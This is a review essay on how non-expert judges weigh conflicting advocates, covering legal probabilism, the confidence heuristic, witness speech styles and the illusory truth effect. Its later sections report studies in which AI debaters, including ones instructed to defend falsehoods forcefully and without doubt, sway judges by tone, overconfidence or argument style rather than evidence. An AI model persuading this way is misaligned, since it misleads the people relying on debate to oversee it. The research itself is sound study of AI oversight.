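# How Unsophisticated Judges Weigh Conflicting Claims from Opposing Advocates

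## What it means to judge two opposing claims on their merits

When two people contradict each other, jurors, voters and committee members often have to choose between them without having seen or studied the matter themselves. Psychologists, legal scholars, philosophers and economists have studied how people make that choice. More recently, AI safety researchers have studied it too, because in one proposal for supervising AI, called AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks one. Researchers in all these fields ask how much the verdict depends on the evidence and how much on the way each side presents its case.

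*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) describes a dispute adapted from a real lawsuit. David Thornton, a union representative, is visiting employees on the floor of a drugstore. The manager tells him to meet them in a back room during their breaks or leave, and threatens him with arrest if he does neither. Thornton refuses, the police handcuff him and hold him briefly, and nothing comes of the charges. He sues for false arrest. His side argues that the store had allowed such conversations for three years and used the arrest to intimidate him. The store's side argues that the union contract gave the manager the right to make this demand, and that the conversations had been taking up too much time.

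The judge here is whoever has to decide between these accounts, whether a juror, a voter or a magistrate. An advocate is a party who argues for one fixed answer and gains if the judge accepts it. The merit of a case is how strongly its evidence and reasoning support the conclusion. Thornton's lawyer may also speak without hesitation, speak last, or talk for twice as long as the opponent. These are presentational cues, features of how a case is argued that can sway a judge without adding evidence.

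### What an unsophisticated judge lacks

The word "unsophisticated" comes from economics. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties who supply verifiable information brings out everything relevant. It generally does not when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though competition can protect even a naive judge under some conditions. In this report, an unsophisticated judge is one who cannot check the advocates' claims independently and does not fully allow for their motives and selective presentation. This has little to do with intelligence, and a good surgeon on the jury in a patent case would be unsophisticated in this sense.

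In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) distinguishes two kinds of statements in an expert's argument. Exoteric statements lie outside the specialty, and a layperson may be able to check them. Esoteric statements usually make up a large part of the argument, and a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. The layperson will also struggle to judge how well the premises support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that a third expert would raise.

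Eyewitnesses are easier to judge. In Goldman's example, a juror hears two people give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror could in principle learn from others whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees. But a juror confined to the courtroom learns these facts only if one of the sides presents them.

Brenner and colleagues measured the remaining weakness, the failure to allow for what an advocate leaves out. In their first experiment, students read the background to six cases and, for some of them, the arguments of one side. They knew that a "jury" of 20 other students had read both sides, and they guessed how many of the 20 had voted for the plaintiff. The average guess was 12.3 among students who read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's, and 11.3 among those who read both. The arguments contained no facts beyond the background,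 so the one-sided readers could have worked out most of the other side's reply. The one-sided readers also gave narrower margins of error than students who had read both sides, although their guesses were no more accurate. When actors delivered longer speeches on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes.

People seem able to correct for this, but they don't do it unprompted. In a further experiment, some students first had to say whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the two one-sided readings was 7.1 votes without that question and 2.7 with it.

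These students were predicting votes, though, and a judge in a real dispute hears both sides. A narrower version of the problem plausibly carries over. Each advocate still chooses which facts to present, some facts may suit neither of them, and nobody prompts the judge to ask what is missing.

### A yardstick for merit

To say that a cue led a judge astray, one needs a standard for where the evidence pointed. Probability theory supplies one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets it out in a form that suits two competing claims:

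posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability of the first claim divided by that of the second, before the judge considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first claim, one below 1 favours the second, and a ratio of 1 should leave the judge's odds unchanged. If there are several independent items of evidence, the judge multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for each item.

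Suppose the question in Thornton's case is the manager's motive, and that only two motives are possible: to intimidate the union (side A) or to save working time (side B). Let the prior odds be even. The manager enforced a rule that the store had ignored for three years; say that this is four times as likely if the motive was intimidation. Nobody pursued the charges; say that this is three times as likely on the same assumption. Now imagine that the store produces a memo from the month before, in which the manager complains about lost working time, and that such a memo is six times as likely if side B is right. Its ratio for side A is therefore 1/6:

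1 × 4 × 3 × 1/6 = 2

The odds are 2 to 1 for intimidation, which is side A's account. When the two claims cover all the possibilities, a claim's probability is its odds divided by one plus its odds, so side A's account has a probability of 2/(1 + 2), or 2/3.

Side A leads because its evidence is stronger overall, not because it has more items. If the memo were 20 times as likely under side B's account, side A would still have more items, but its odds would be 12/20, a probability of about 38 percent. The contract clause has a ratio of 1 on the question of motive, because it was in force whatever the manager wanted. It may matter a great deal in law, but it isn't evidence about motive, however often the store's lawyer returns to it.

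Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent, meaning that once the motive is fixed, one item does not make another more likely. Suppose side A's second item had been testimony from a colleague who knew about the three years only from Thornton. That testimony would add nothing, so its ratio would be 1 and the odds would drop to 4/6, putting side B ahead. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which gain no credibility from a fourth teller if all four uncritically accepted them from the same source.

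Courts have made serious errors in comparing opposing claims. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring the chance of a single such death, which ignores the possibility that genes and home environment put both children at risk. It was also not compared with the chance of two murders by the same mother, which is very small too. The *Legal Probabilism* entry, using rough numbers for illustration, puts that chance at 1 in 100 million. The two deaths are equally certain under either account, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds of murder against natural death are 0.73 to 1. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

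A claim can have strong evidence behind it and still be probably false. Evidence that raises a claim's probability from 0.1 percent to 35 percent is very strong, but a judge may still be right to reject the claim. A verdict against the side with the stronger evidence therefore does not by itself prove bias.

Legal probabilism, the programme of analysing trials in this way, remains a minority view among legal scholars. Critics object that nobody can supply the numbers and that fact-finders don't reason like this. These objections are stronger against using the formula to reach verdicts than against using it as a standard of comparison, where it mostly has to show in which direction an item of evidence should change a judgment and roughly by how much.

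### When a cue carries information

The same arithmetic applies to cues. If 60 of every 100 witnesses who are right answer without hesitating, but only 30 of every 100 who are wrong do, an unhesitating answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a judge who ignores it loses useful information. If lawyers then coach every witness, so that 90 of every 100 in both groups answer without hesitating, the ratio falls to 1. A judge who still treats an unhesitating answer as a sign of knowledge is using a rule that worked only before the coaching.

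Goldman defends a careful version of such reasoning. A layperson who cannot follow the evidence may still notice that one expert offers a rebuttal to every point while the other never does, which is some indication that the first has greater expertise. Quick and smooth replies may be a further sign, since they suggest that the speaker has met the objections before, but Goldman considers them much weaker evidence because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give such replies without knowing the subject. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's remark that demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial legal systems.

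*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic. A layperson faced with conflicting experts can assess either the issue or the experts. The reply calls the first approach extremely unpromising and doubts that novices can reliably do the second. But a cue's usefulness is partly an empirical question and will differ between a chat among colleagues and a trial with paid witnesses.

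### Separating a cue from the truth

If confident advocates win more often, their confidence may have persuaded the judge, or they may have had better evidence and been confident because of it. An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by giving a cue such as confidence to the true side in some cases and the false side in others, then measuring how far judges' decisions shift towards the side that has it.

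In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took detective stories with known culprits and had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. For each story they made a plain debate, and then versions in which one debater's arguments and rebuttals took on a particular style, such as heavy jargon, while the opponent's words stayed the same. They gave each version to people who had to name the culprit.

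The analysis labels the two debaters A and B. A variable X equals +1 when A has the style, −1 when B has it, and 0 in the plain debate. The model is

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

where α captures the judges' leaning in the plain debate and β the pull of the style. To express that pull in percentage points, Liu and colleagues compute

shift = ½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. If A would win 65 percent of verdicts with the style and 45 percent when B has it, the shift is 10 points. The halving is there because moving the style from B to A covers two steps, from B to nobody and from nobody to A.

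A shift of this kind measures the cue's influence on judges, which need not lower their average accuracy. Suppose judges pick the true side 70 percent of the time without the cue, 80 percent when the true side has it, and 60 percent when the false side does. If each side has the cue equally often, judges are still right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy falls when the false side uses the cue more often or more effectively.

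The design also depends on the cue adding no evidence, which is hard to arrange. In the long-winded versions, Liu and colleagues gave the debater an additional supporting reason, so a judge who moved towards the longer case may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

### Careful processing and surface cues

Whether judges rely on cues depends partly on how hard they think. Two theories from around 1980 describe this in similar terms. Petty and Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's prestige. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished systematic processing, which is careful, from heuristic processing, which uses simple rules such as "experts are usually right". Systematic processing requires both the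 ability and the wish to think about an issue (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015), while heuristic processing requires little of either.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) is the clearest early test. In the study, 145 students heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to take a comprehensive exam. Half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. Half were told that the arguments came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and the others that they came from a high-school class. Half were also told that the exam might start the next year, when it would affect them, and the rest that it might start in ten years.

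When the exam was close, strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than weak ones on a standardised attitude scale, and the prestigious source added only about 0.1. When the exam was far off, the arguments made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7. The two influences partly overlapped, because students who heard strong arguments also rated the speaker as much better qualified. The arguments affected this rating more than the speaker's label did.

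Chaiken's own evidence is patchier. In her first experiment, students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments, and the others to how likable the speaker was, but direct statistical tests of the difference between the groups were far from significant. A second experiment, with 80 students, did find the predicted interaction. Petty and colleagues also pointed out a problem with the measure. A listener can notice that there are six arguments instead of two without thinking about any of them, so the number itself can work as a cue.

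Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two modes and argue for a single one. The odds formula supports their view to the extent that it treats a credential and an argument alike, as items with a likelihood ratio. Whether there is one mode or two, motivation and ability still help predict when credentials will outweigh arguments. None of these experiments included an opponent who replied, and a proposal about exams has no correct answer in the way a question about who committed a crime does. The experiments show what changes people's opinions, but not how often people end up believing the truth.

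Chaiken named jurors' verdicts as a case where the consequences for other people should encourage systematic thought. That is a reasonable hope in Thornton's case, since anyone can follow an argument about a store rule. If the same jurors heard two toxicologists disagree about a lethal dose, they would care just as much about getting it right. But they would be much less able to follow the arguments, while all of them could notice how sure each toxicologist sounded.

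## How confident each advocate sounds

A juror who cannot follow either toxicologist and sides with the one who sounds surer is using the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that the more confident speaker probably knows more. The rule depends on three steps: good information makes a speaker more certain, the speaker's manner conveys that certainty, and the listener, who cannot inspect the information, relies on the speaker's manner and defers. Listeners can keep deferring after the first two steps have stopped working, which is the main worry when speakers gain by winning.

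Thomas and McFadyen proposed the idea in 1995 using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. Price and Stone (2004) reached it independently through experiments, reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students compared two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the advisor's confidence roughly matched how often the advice proved right. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and the third suggested that confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought an advisor had made. Yet Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that both advisors predicted the same direction for every stock. The overconfident one only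 added 15 percentage points of confidence, so the two were right equally often.

### A rule for partners

Thomas and McFadyen's model explains why deferring can be sensible, but only for people who want the same outcome. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, created such a situation in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick out a suspect from the same nine photographs. Each student also had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the partner could not see. In the key rounds, one student's likeness closely resembled one of the faces, while the other's resembled none of them. Each pair could talk for up to two minutes, and then the students wrote down their answers separately. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose differently.

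These payments make honesty worthwhile. In a pilot study, people working alone found the right face 73 percent of the time with a good likeness and 7 percent of the time with a poor one. Suppose a pair always agrees. If they follow the student with the good likeness, each earns on average

0.73 × 40p + 0.27 × 20p ≈ 35p

If they follow the other student, the same calculation gives about 21p. A badly informed student who bluffs successfully therefore loses about 13p a round.

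The second and third experiments replaced the faces with geometric shapes. Students had to say which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and one student in each pair had a target that made this easy. The table shows how confident students felt after the discussion and how often they persuaded their partner.

| Experiment | Students | Confidence with strong / weak evidence (0–100) | Rounds on which the student with strong / weak evidence prevailed |
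|---|---|---|---|
| 1: faces | 56 | 70 / 57 | 61% / 32% |
| 2: shapes | 82 | 84 / 68 | 86% / 8% |
| 3: shapes, in person or by text | 78 | 82 / 71 | 85% / 10% |

The 32 percent in the first row probably overstates how often the weaker evidence won. Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on a wrong face as a win for the student with the poor likeness, but students with a good likeness sometimes argued for a wrong face too.

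In the third experiment, half the pairs talked face to face and half typed messages from separate rooms. The researchers expected the typists to do worse, since they could not see or hear each other, but found no significant difference. A judge who reads a transcript instead of watching the speakers may therefore still be able to tell how sure they are.

Timing seems to be one of the signals. Students with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73 percent of rounds. Students who did this more often also persuaded their partners more often, with correlations of about 0.40 when their evidence was strong and 0.43 when it was weak. Just speaking first was not significantly related to persuasion, perhaps because people often opened with a question, such as which answer their partner preferred. Personality mattered little overall, but in the third experiment more dominant and less open students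 were more persuasive when their evidence was weak.

These results are good evidence that the better-informed partner usually prevails, but weaker evidence that confidence is the reason, because Pulford and colleagues varied the students' evidence rather than varying their confidence directly. The better-informed student could also have won by describing the evidence, and pairs in the face task did discuss ears and hairstyles at length. That explanation fits the shape task less well, because many conversations consisted of little more than one student proposing an answer and the other accepting it.

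### Why the justification fails for opponents

If the payments change so that a speaker earns 40p only when the judge picks that speaker's answer, a badly informed speaker will probably lose by admitting doubt but may win by hiding it. Both speakers then have a reason to sound certain, whatever they know. If they sound equally certain, their confidence doesn't help the judge tell which of them is better informed.

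Pulford and colleagues accept this limit. For example, they expect a customer to be unimpressed when a used-car dealer assures them that a car is good for another five years. Their experiments included only partners, so they did not test this prediction.

Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) found direct evidence that rivals adjust the confidence they express. They had people state how well they thought they had done on an IQ test before deciding whether to enter a two-player contest that the higher scorer would win. Men overstated their confidence when scaring off the opponent was the better strategy, and both men and women understated it when they stood to gain from luring the opponent in. Despite these strategic incentives, players still responded to each other's statements, and tended to enter when their own stated confidence was the higher of the two.

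### Sounding sure in court

If words alone can convey confidence, a witness's phrasing may matter a good deal. In *Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) studied how witnesses speak, using more than 150 hours of recordings from every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, during the summer of 1974. Work of this kind led to a distinction between powerless speech, which contains many hedges ("sort of", "I think") and hesitations ("um"), and powerful speech, which contains few.

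Erickson and colleagues tested the difference in 1978 by having a witness give the same evidence in one style or the other. Listeners and readers formed a better impression of the witness who used the powerful style, and later research has generally agreed. A good impression doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict, however, and there is less research on verdicts. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) reports a simulated trial in which speakers who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Hedges and hesitations also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was.

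The speaker's expertise also matters. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, it changed how hedges affected the speaker's apparent authority and how hesitations such as "um" affected listeners' attitudes to the message.

According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people inclined to reflective thinking rate moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors who make several predictions can also look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. Listening this way is more discerning, but an advocate who knows about it can imitate the pattern too.

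### When honest confidence misleads

Confidence can mislead even when nobody is bluffing. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) calculated how well pairs would have done by always adopting the more confident member's answer. They used data from 29 pairs of men who had watched two brief displays and judged which one contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Each man first gave a private answer and a confidence rating.

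The rule was more accurate than the better man alone when the two were similarly good at the task, with the weaker man's sensitivity more than about 60 percent of his partner's. Below that level, the pair would have done better to ignore the weaker man, because he was sometimes the more confident of the two when he was wrong.

Pairs who made their own joint decisions did better than the rule when the two men differed in ability. They tended to follow the man whose confidence better predicted whether he was right. But they had 256 rounds and feedback to learn this from, while a juror typically hears an expert witness once.

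Certain questions also produce misplaced confidence in nearly everyone. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, explain this with a simple model. An expert samples a few pieces of evidence, goes with the majority, and is more confident when the majority is more lopsided. Suppose the expert samples three pieces, each with a 30 percent chance of pointing to the right answer. All three will point to the right answer 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³) and to the wrong one 34.3 percent of the time (0.7³). An expert whose evidence all agrees is therefore fully confident but wrong about 93 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when the evidence splits two to one.

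Litvinova and colleagues call cases "kind" when the evidence tends to point the right way and "wicked" when it tends to point the wrong way. Most fields should contain more kind cases than wicked ones, so following the more confident judgment helps on average. The model's account of confidence also fits real diagnoses. In a group of 102 radiologists reading mammograms, each tended to be more confident about images on which the group agreed, whether or not the majority was right. A judge who hears one confident expert usually cannot tell whether the case is wicked.

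How well an eyewitness's confidence indicates accuracy depends on the circumstances. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that a witness who is highly confident when first identifying a suspect is surprisingly accurate, provided the police ran the test properly. An unfair line-up can seriously reduce the accuracy of even a highly confident identification. Jurors should therefore ask how sure the witness was at the first identification, and how the police conducted it, before giving much weight to how sure the witness sounds at trial.

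### What a judge has to learn

People rely more on another person's confidence when they are unsure of their own answer. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026) asked 203 Americans to estimate how many animals were in a picture, and 213 others to predict state results in the 2020 presidential election. Participants then saw another person's estimate and confidence, and could revise their own answer. In the animal task, a confident peer increased the revision by 12 percent of the distance between the two estimates when participants were unsure of themselves, and by 5 percent when they were sure. In the election task, the increases were 8 and 5 percent. Participants did not learn during the task who had been right. Unsophisticated judges will presumably often be unsure of their own answers.

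*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the study's two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, placing a campus thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Readers found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure one more credible when there was. An unsure witness who erred was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a certain witness who did not.

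The second experiment is closer to a dispute between advocates. In it, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Then they believed the hesitant one more. In further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that credibility depended on whether a witness's level of confidence had been justified, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

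These readers received the correction without having to look for it. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when they do have to look. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. They knew that the advisor had seen a full-body picture. The advisors were fictional, and the experimenters set their confidence and accuracy independently. Confident advisors claimed to be about 95 percent sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30 percent. Accurate advisors were right every time over five photographs, and inaccurate ones were wrong every time. The measure of influence was

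influence = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

so that 0 means no change and 1 usually means that the participant adopted the advice.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. With this feedback, advisors' confidence had no significant effect on their influence, but their accuracy had a large one (0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones). Participants rated confident advisors who were wrong as the least credible, at 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for unconfident advisors who were equally wrong.

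The second study, with 377 participants, varied how easily they could find out whether the advisor had been right. Some found out for free after each photograph, some never found out, and others could give up one lottery ticket to find out. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Influence of confident advisors | Influence of unconfident advisors |
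|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (no significant difference) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When participants had to pay for feedback, 56 percent never bought any. Having a confident advisor made them less likely to buy it. Of the participants with a confident advisor, 35 percent bought feedback at least once, compared with 53 percent of those with an unconfident one, although both kinds of advisor were wrong equally often. Among participants who never paid, confident advisors had about twice the influence of unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who did pay, the difference disappeared. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

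Before the verdict, the judge therefore has to learn whether particular claims by this speaker were right and how sure the speaker sounded when making them. It should preferably take the judge no effort or expense to learn this, since a confident speaker makes people less inclined to check.

Even then, mild overconfidence is hard to spot. A speaker who claims to be 95 percent sure but is right only half the time makes ten times as many errors as the claim implies (50 percent against 5), so one error is strong evidence of overconfidence. But a speaker who claims to be 80 percent sure and is right 65 percent of the time makes only 1.75 times as many errors as the claim implies (35 percent against 20), and every correct answer counts slightly in the speaker's favour. This may be partly why the students in Price and Stone's experiments kept preferring the overconfident advisor even though they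 saw how the stocks had turned out.

A trial rarely supplies such a record. When toxicologists disagree about a lethal dose, for example, jurors don't learn the true figure during the testimony. They depend on one side to expose a mistake that they can recognise as one, which is part of the purpose of cross-examination. The mistake may also be about something minor, and a witness who misremembers the morning could still be right about the accident in the afternoon.

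### AI speakers

Developers can instruct a language model to sound certain about anything. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, while another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, under instructions to show no doubt. A third copy read both answers in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence. The judges were language models, so the results do not show how people would have decided.

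Agarwal and Khanna ran this with five openly available models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which were small even for 2025, and with limits of 30 to 300 words per answer. They counted how often the falsehood won, and they also weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

A judge that is wrong on 3 questions out of 10 has a plain override rate of 30 percent. If its confidence averages 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.5 when it is right, the weighted rate is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 3.5), or about 44 percent.

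All five models sometimes chose the forceful falsehood, often with high confidence. Most had their lowest weighted rate when answers could be 90 to 120 words long. But the false answer was always the forceful one. Some of the errors may have come from the judges' own misconceptions, which TruthfulQA is meant to expose, and the design cannot separate these from the effect of tone.

Debating models also tend to expect to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between ten models that are now several generations old. After each of three rounds, both debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should add up to about 100 percent. But debaters put their own chances at 72.9 percent on average after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent after the closing ones. In 61.7 percent of the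 debates, both sides' final estimates were 75 percent or higher.

A strong model might reasonably expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, average confidence started at 50 percent and rose to 57.1. Human college debaters in an earlier study put their chances at about 65 percent on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did. The experiment did not test whether this confidence makes debaters more persuasive to human or model judges. It does suggest that a model debater's stated confidence, even if honestly reported, would be little help to a judge in deciding which side has the better case. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points.

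A forceful argument doesn't show what a model believes either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), four models attacked their opponents more when defending positions contrary to their prior beliefs. They also tended to cite more evidence in these cases, and in direct comparisons the judge rated these arguments clearer and more relevant than those for positions the models held.

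## Repetition and ease of processing

An advocate who sounds no surer than the opponent can still become more persuasive by making a claim easier to take in, for example by repeating it or using a better microphone. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy a message is to perceive, understand or recall, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth.

Suppose a lawyer tells the jury on Monday that a car was 20 metres from a child when the child ran into the road, and repeats this on Tuesday. The jurors understand the sentence more easily the second time. That ease feels like familiarity, because the things people process easily are mostly things they have met before. Familiarity in turn suggests truth, because a claim that many people make is more likely to be right than one that only one person makes. Like an unhesitating answer, familiarity is some evidence that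 a claim is true, unless someone has deliberately produced it.

People notice how easy a message is to process without noticing why. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman et al., 2021) cites a 1999 experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed claims in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were less likely to believe the same claim when it was hard to read. But making a statement easier to understand does not always make it more believable. Earlier research suggested that concretely worded statements feel truer than abstract ones, but when Henderson tried to replicate this for a thesis, neither of two experiments found an effect large enough to matter.

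*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated questions faster and also lean towards answering "true". The referential theory, a rival to the ease-of-processing account, puts less weight on the feeling of ease. It holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement fits together better the next time. The two accounts make the same prediction in most experiments.

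### The illusory truth effect

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer after meeting it before. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) held three sessions, two weeks apart, and at each one asked students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* gives as examples the true statement that in Malaysia a man jailed for drunkenness takes his wife to jail with him, and the false one that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Some statements were repeated at every session. Students' belief in these rose, whether they were true or false, while their belief in the others did not change.

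*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores above about 64 percent of new ones, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The correction was necessary because, in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had found that 96 percent of studies reported a significant result, which suggests that some nonsignificant results were never published. They also found that most experiments repeated trivia word for word within a single session, conditions very different from those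 of a trial.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what people are doing when they first meet a statement. It was 0.42 when they did something irrelevant, such as rating how interesting the statement was, 0.47 when they just read or listened, and only 0.10 when they had to judge at once whether the statement was true. Jurors are presumably closer to this last group, since their job is to judge what they hear. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to wear off after about two days, and many trials last longer than that. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

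In 2015 Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more inclined to believe even statements that contradicted what they knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. They proposed that people rely on fluency first and consult their knowledge only if fluency doesn't settle the matter. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this order. Existing data fitted both accounts about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 people favoured a model in which knowledge comes first. If that is right, a well-informed judge is less vulnerable to repetition than Fazio and colleagues thought. The order makes little difference for a juror listening to toxicologists, because the juror has no knowledge of lethal doses to consult.

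### One repeated voice or several witnesses

Three independent witnesses to a burglary provide better evidence than one witness who describes it three times. In 2012 Foster and colleagues tested whether people respond to this difference. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment and report two replications in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility*.

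Foster's participants watched a six-minute video of an electrician stealing from a client's house and then read three reports of interviews with witnesses. Some details in the reports were false, such as a black cap where the video showed a blue one. A false detail appeared in one report or in all three, and the cover sheets attributed the reports either to one witness or to three. Participants then chose between the true detail and the false one. They made more mistakes when the false detail had appeared in all three reports, but the number of witnesses made no difference. In a second experiment, people who had never seen the video read the same reports, which put them in much the same position as jurors. They were more confident about the repeated claims, again regardless of how many witnesses had made them.

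O'Donnell and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 267 students and a bank robbery from a television series. The students picked the true detail over the false one 56 percent of the time when the false one had appeared once, and 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance, when it had appeared three times. Their accuracy was 49 percent with one witness and 52 percent with three. A number on a cover sheet is easy to overlook, so the second replication used videos in which three actresses with different voices and hair colours played the witnesses. Repetition lowered accuracy from 61 to 54 percent, while accuracy was 58 percent with one witness and 57 percent with three. The effect of repetition fell short of significance in one of the four comparisons across the two experiments.

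Repeating misinformation had an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations across 19 results from 12 studies. The number of witnesses had an average effect of −0.01 standard deviations, but this came from only eight results, all from Foster's experiment and the two replications.

False details also weakened the usual link between confidence and accuracy. More confident students were more often right about details the reports had not misdescribed, but in the first replication, students were right about half the time on misdescribed details, however confident they were. A witness who has picked up a false account from other people can therefore be sincerely confident in it, and a judge who relies on that confidence will make the same mistake.

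Results for news headlines are similar. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio showed 229 Americans headlines next to photographs of the people who had supposedly shared them. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person, and others with three different people. Participants later rated the truth of these and new headlines on a six-point scale. New headlines averaged 3.66, headlines from one person 3.81, and headlines from three people 3.79. In a further experiment, the three people each worded the news differently, as independent sources might, but the averages for one person and three people were still almost identical (3.81 and 3.82).

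Participants had hardly kept track of who shared what. They estimated that 1.9 people had shared a headline when one person had, and 2.1 when three had. The shift in belief was also small, between 0.13 and 0.18 points on the six-point scale across the two experiments. Because all the headlines were true, the shift was in the right direction.

People can take into account whether sources are independent when they see all the information at once. Pillai and Fazio cite work by Connor Desai and colleagues (2022), in which people who read a series of articles on one topic were more confident in a claim made by several independent sources than in one repeated by a single source. Jurors who hear witnesses days apart have to remember which accounts were independent, and a written list of who saw what might help them.

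Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, looked at a related mistake, in which people take one repetitive voice for wide agreement. They told 177 students that five New Jersey homeowners had discussed whether the state should preserve open land. The students then read either one comment in favour, three comments from three homeowners, or the same three comments all from one homeowner called Jim. They estimated what share of all New Jersey homeowners supported the idea:

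| What students read | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| One comment from Jim | 57% |
| Three comments from Jim | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 72% |

Students who correctly remembered that Jim had made all the comments showed the same pattern, so simple confusion about the speakers does not explain it.

Weaver and colleagues report that one person speaking three times was, on average, 90 percent as influential as three people speaking once each. That figure appears to compare the estimates themselves. Measured as a rise above the estimate for a single comment, Jim's two extra comments, which more or less repeated his first, added 9 points in this experiment, and two extra people added 15. By that measure, repetition still had a large effect, about 60 percent of that of the extra people.

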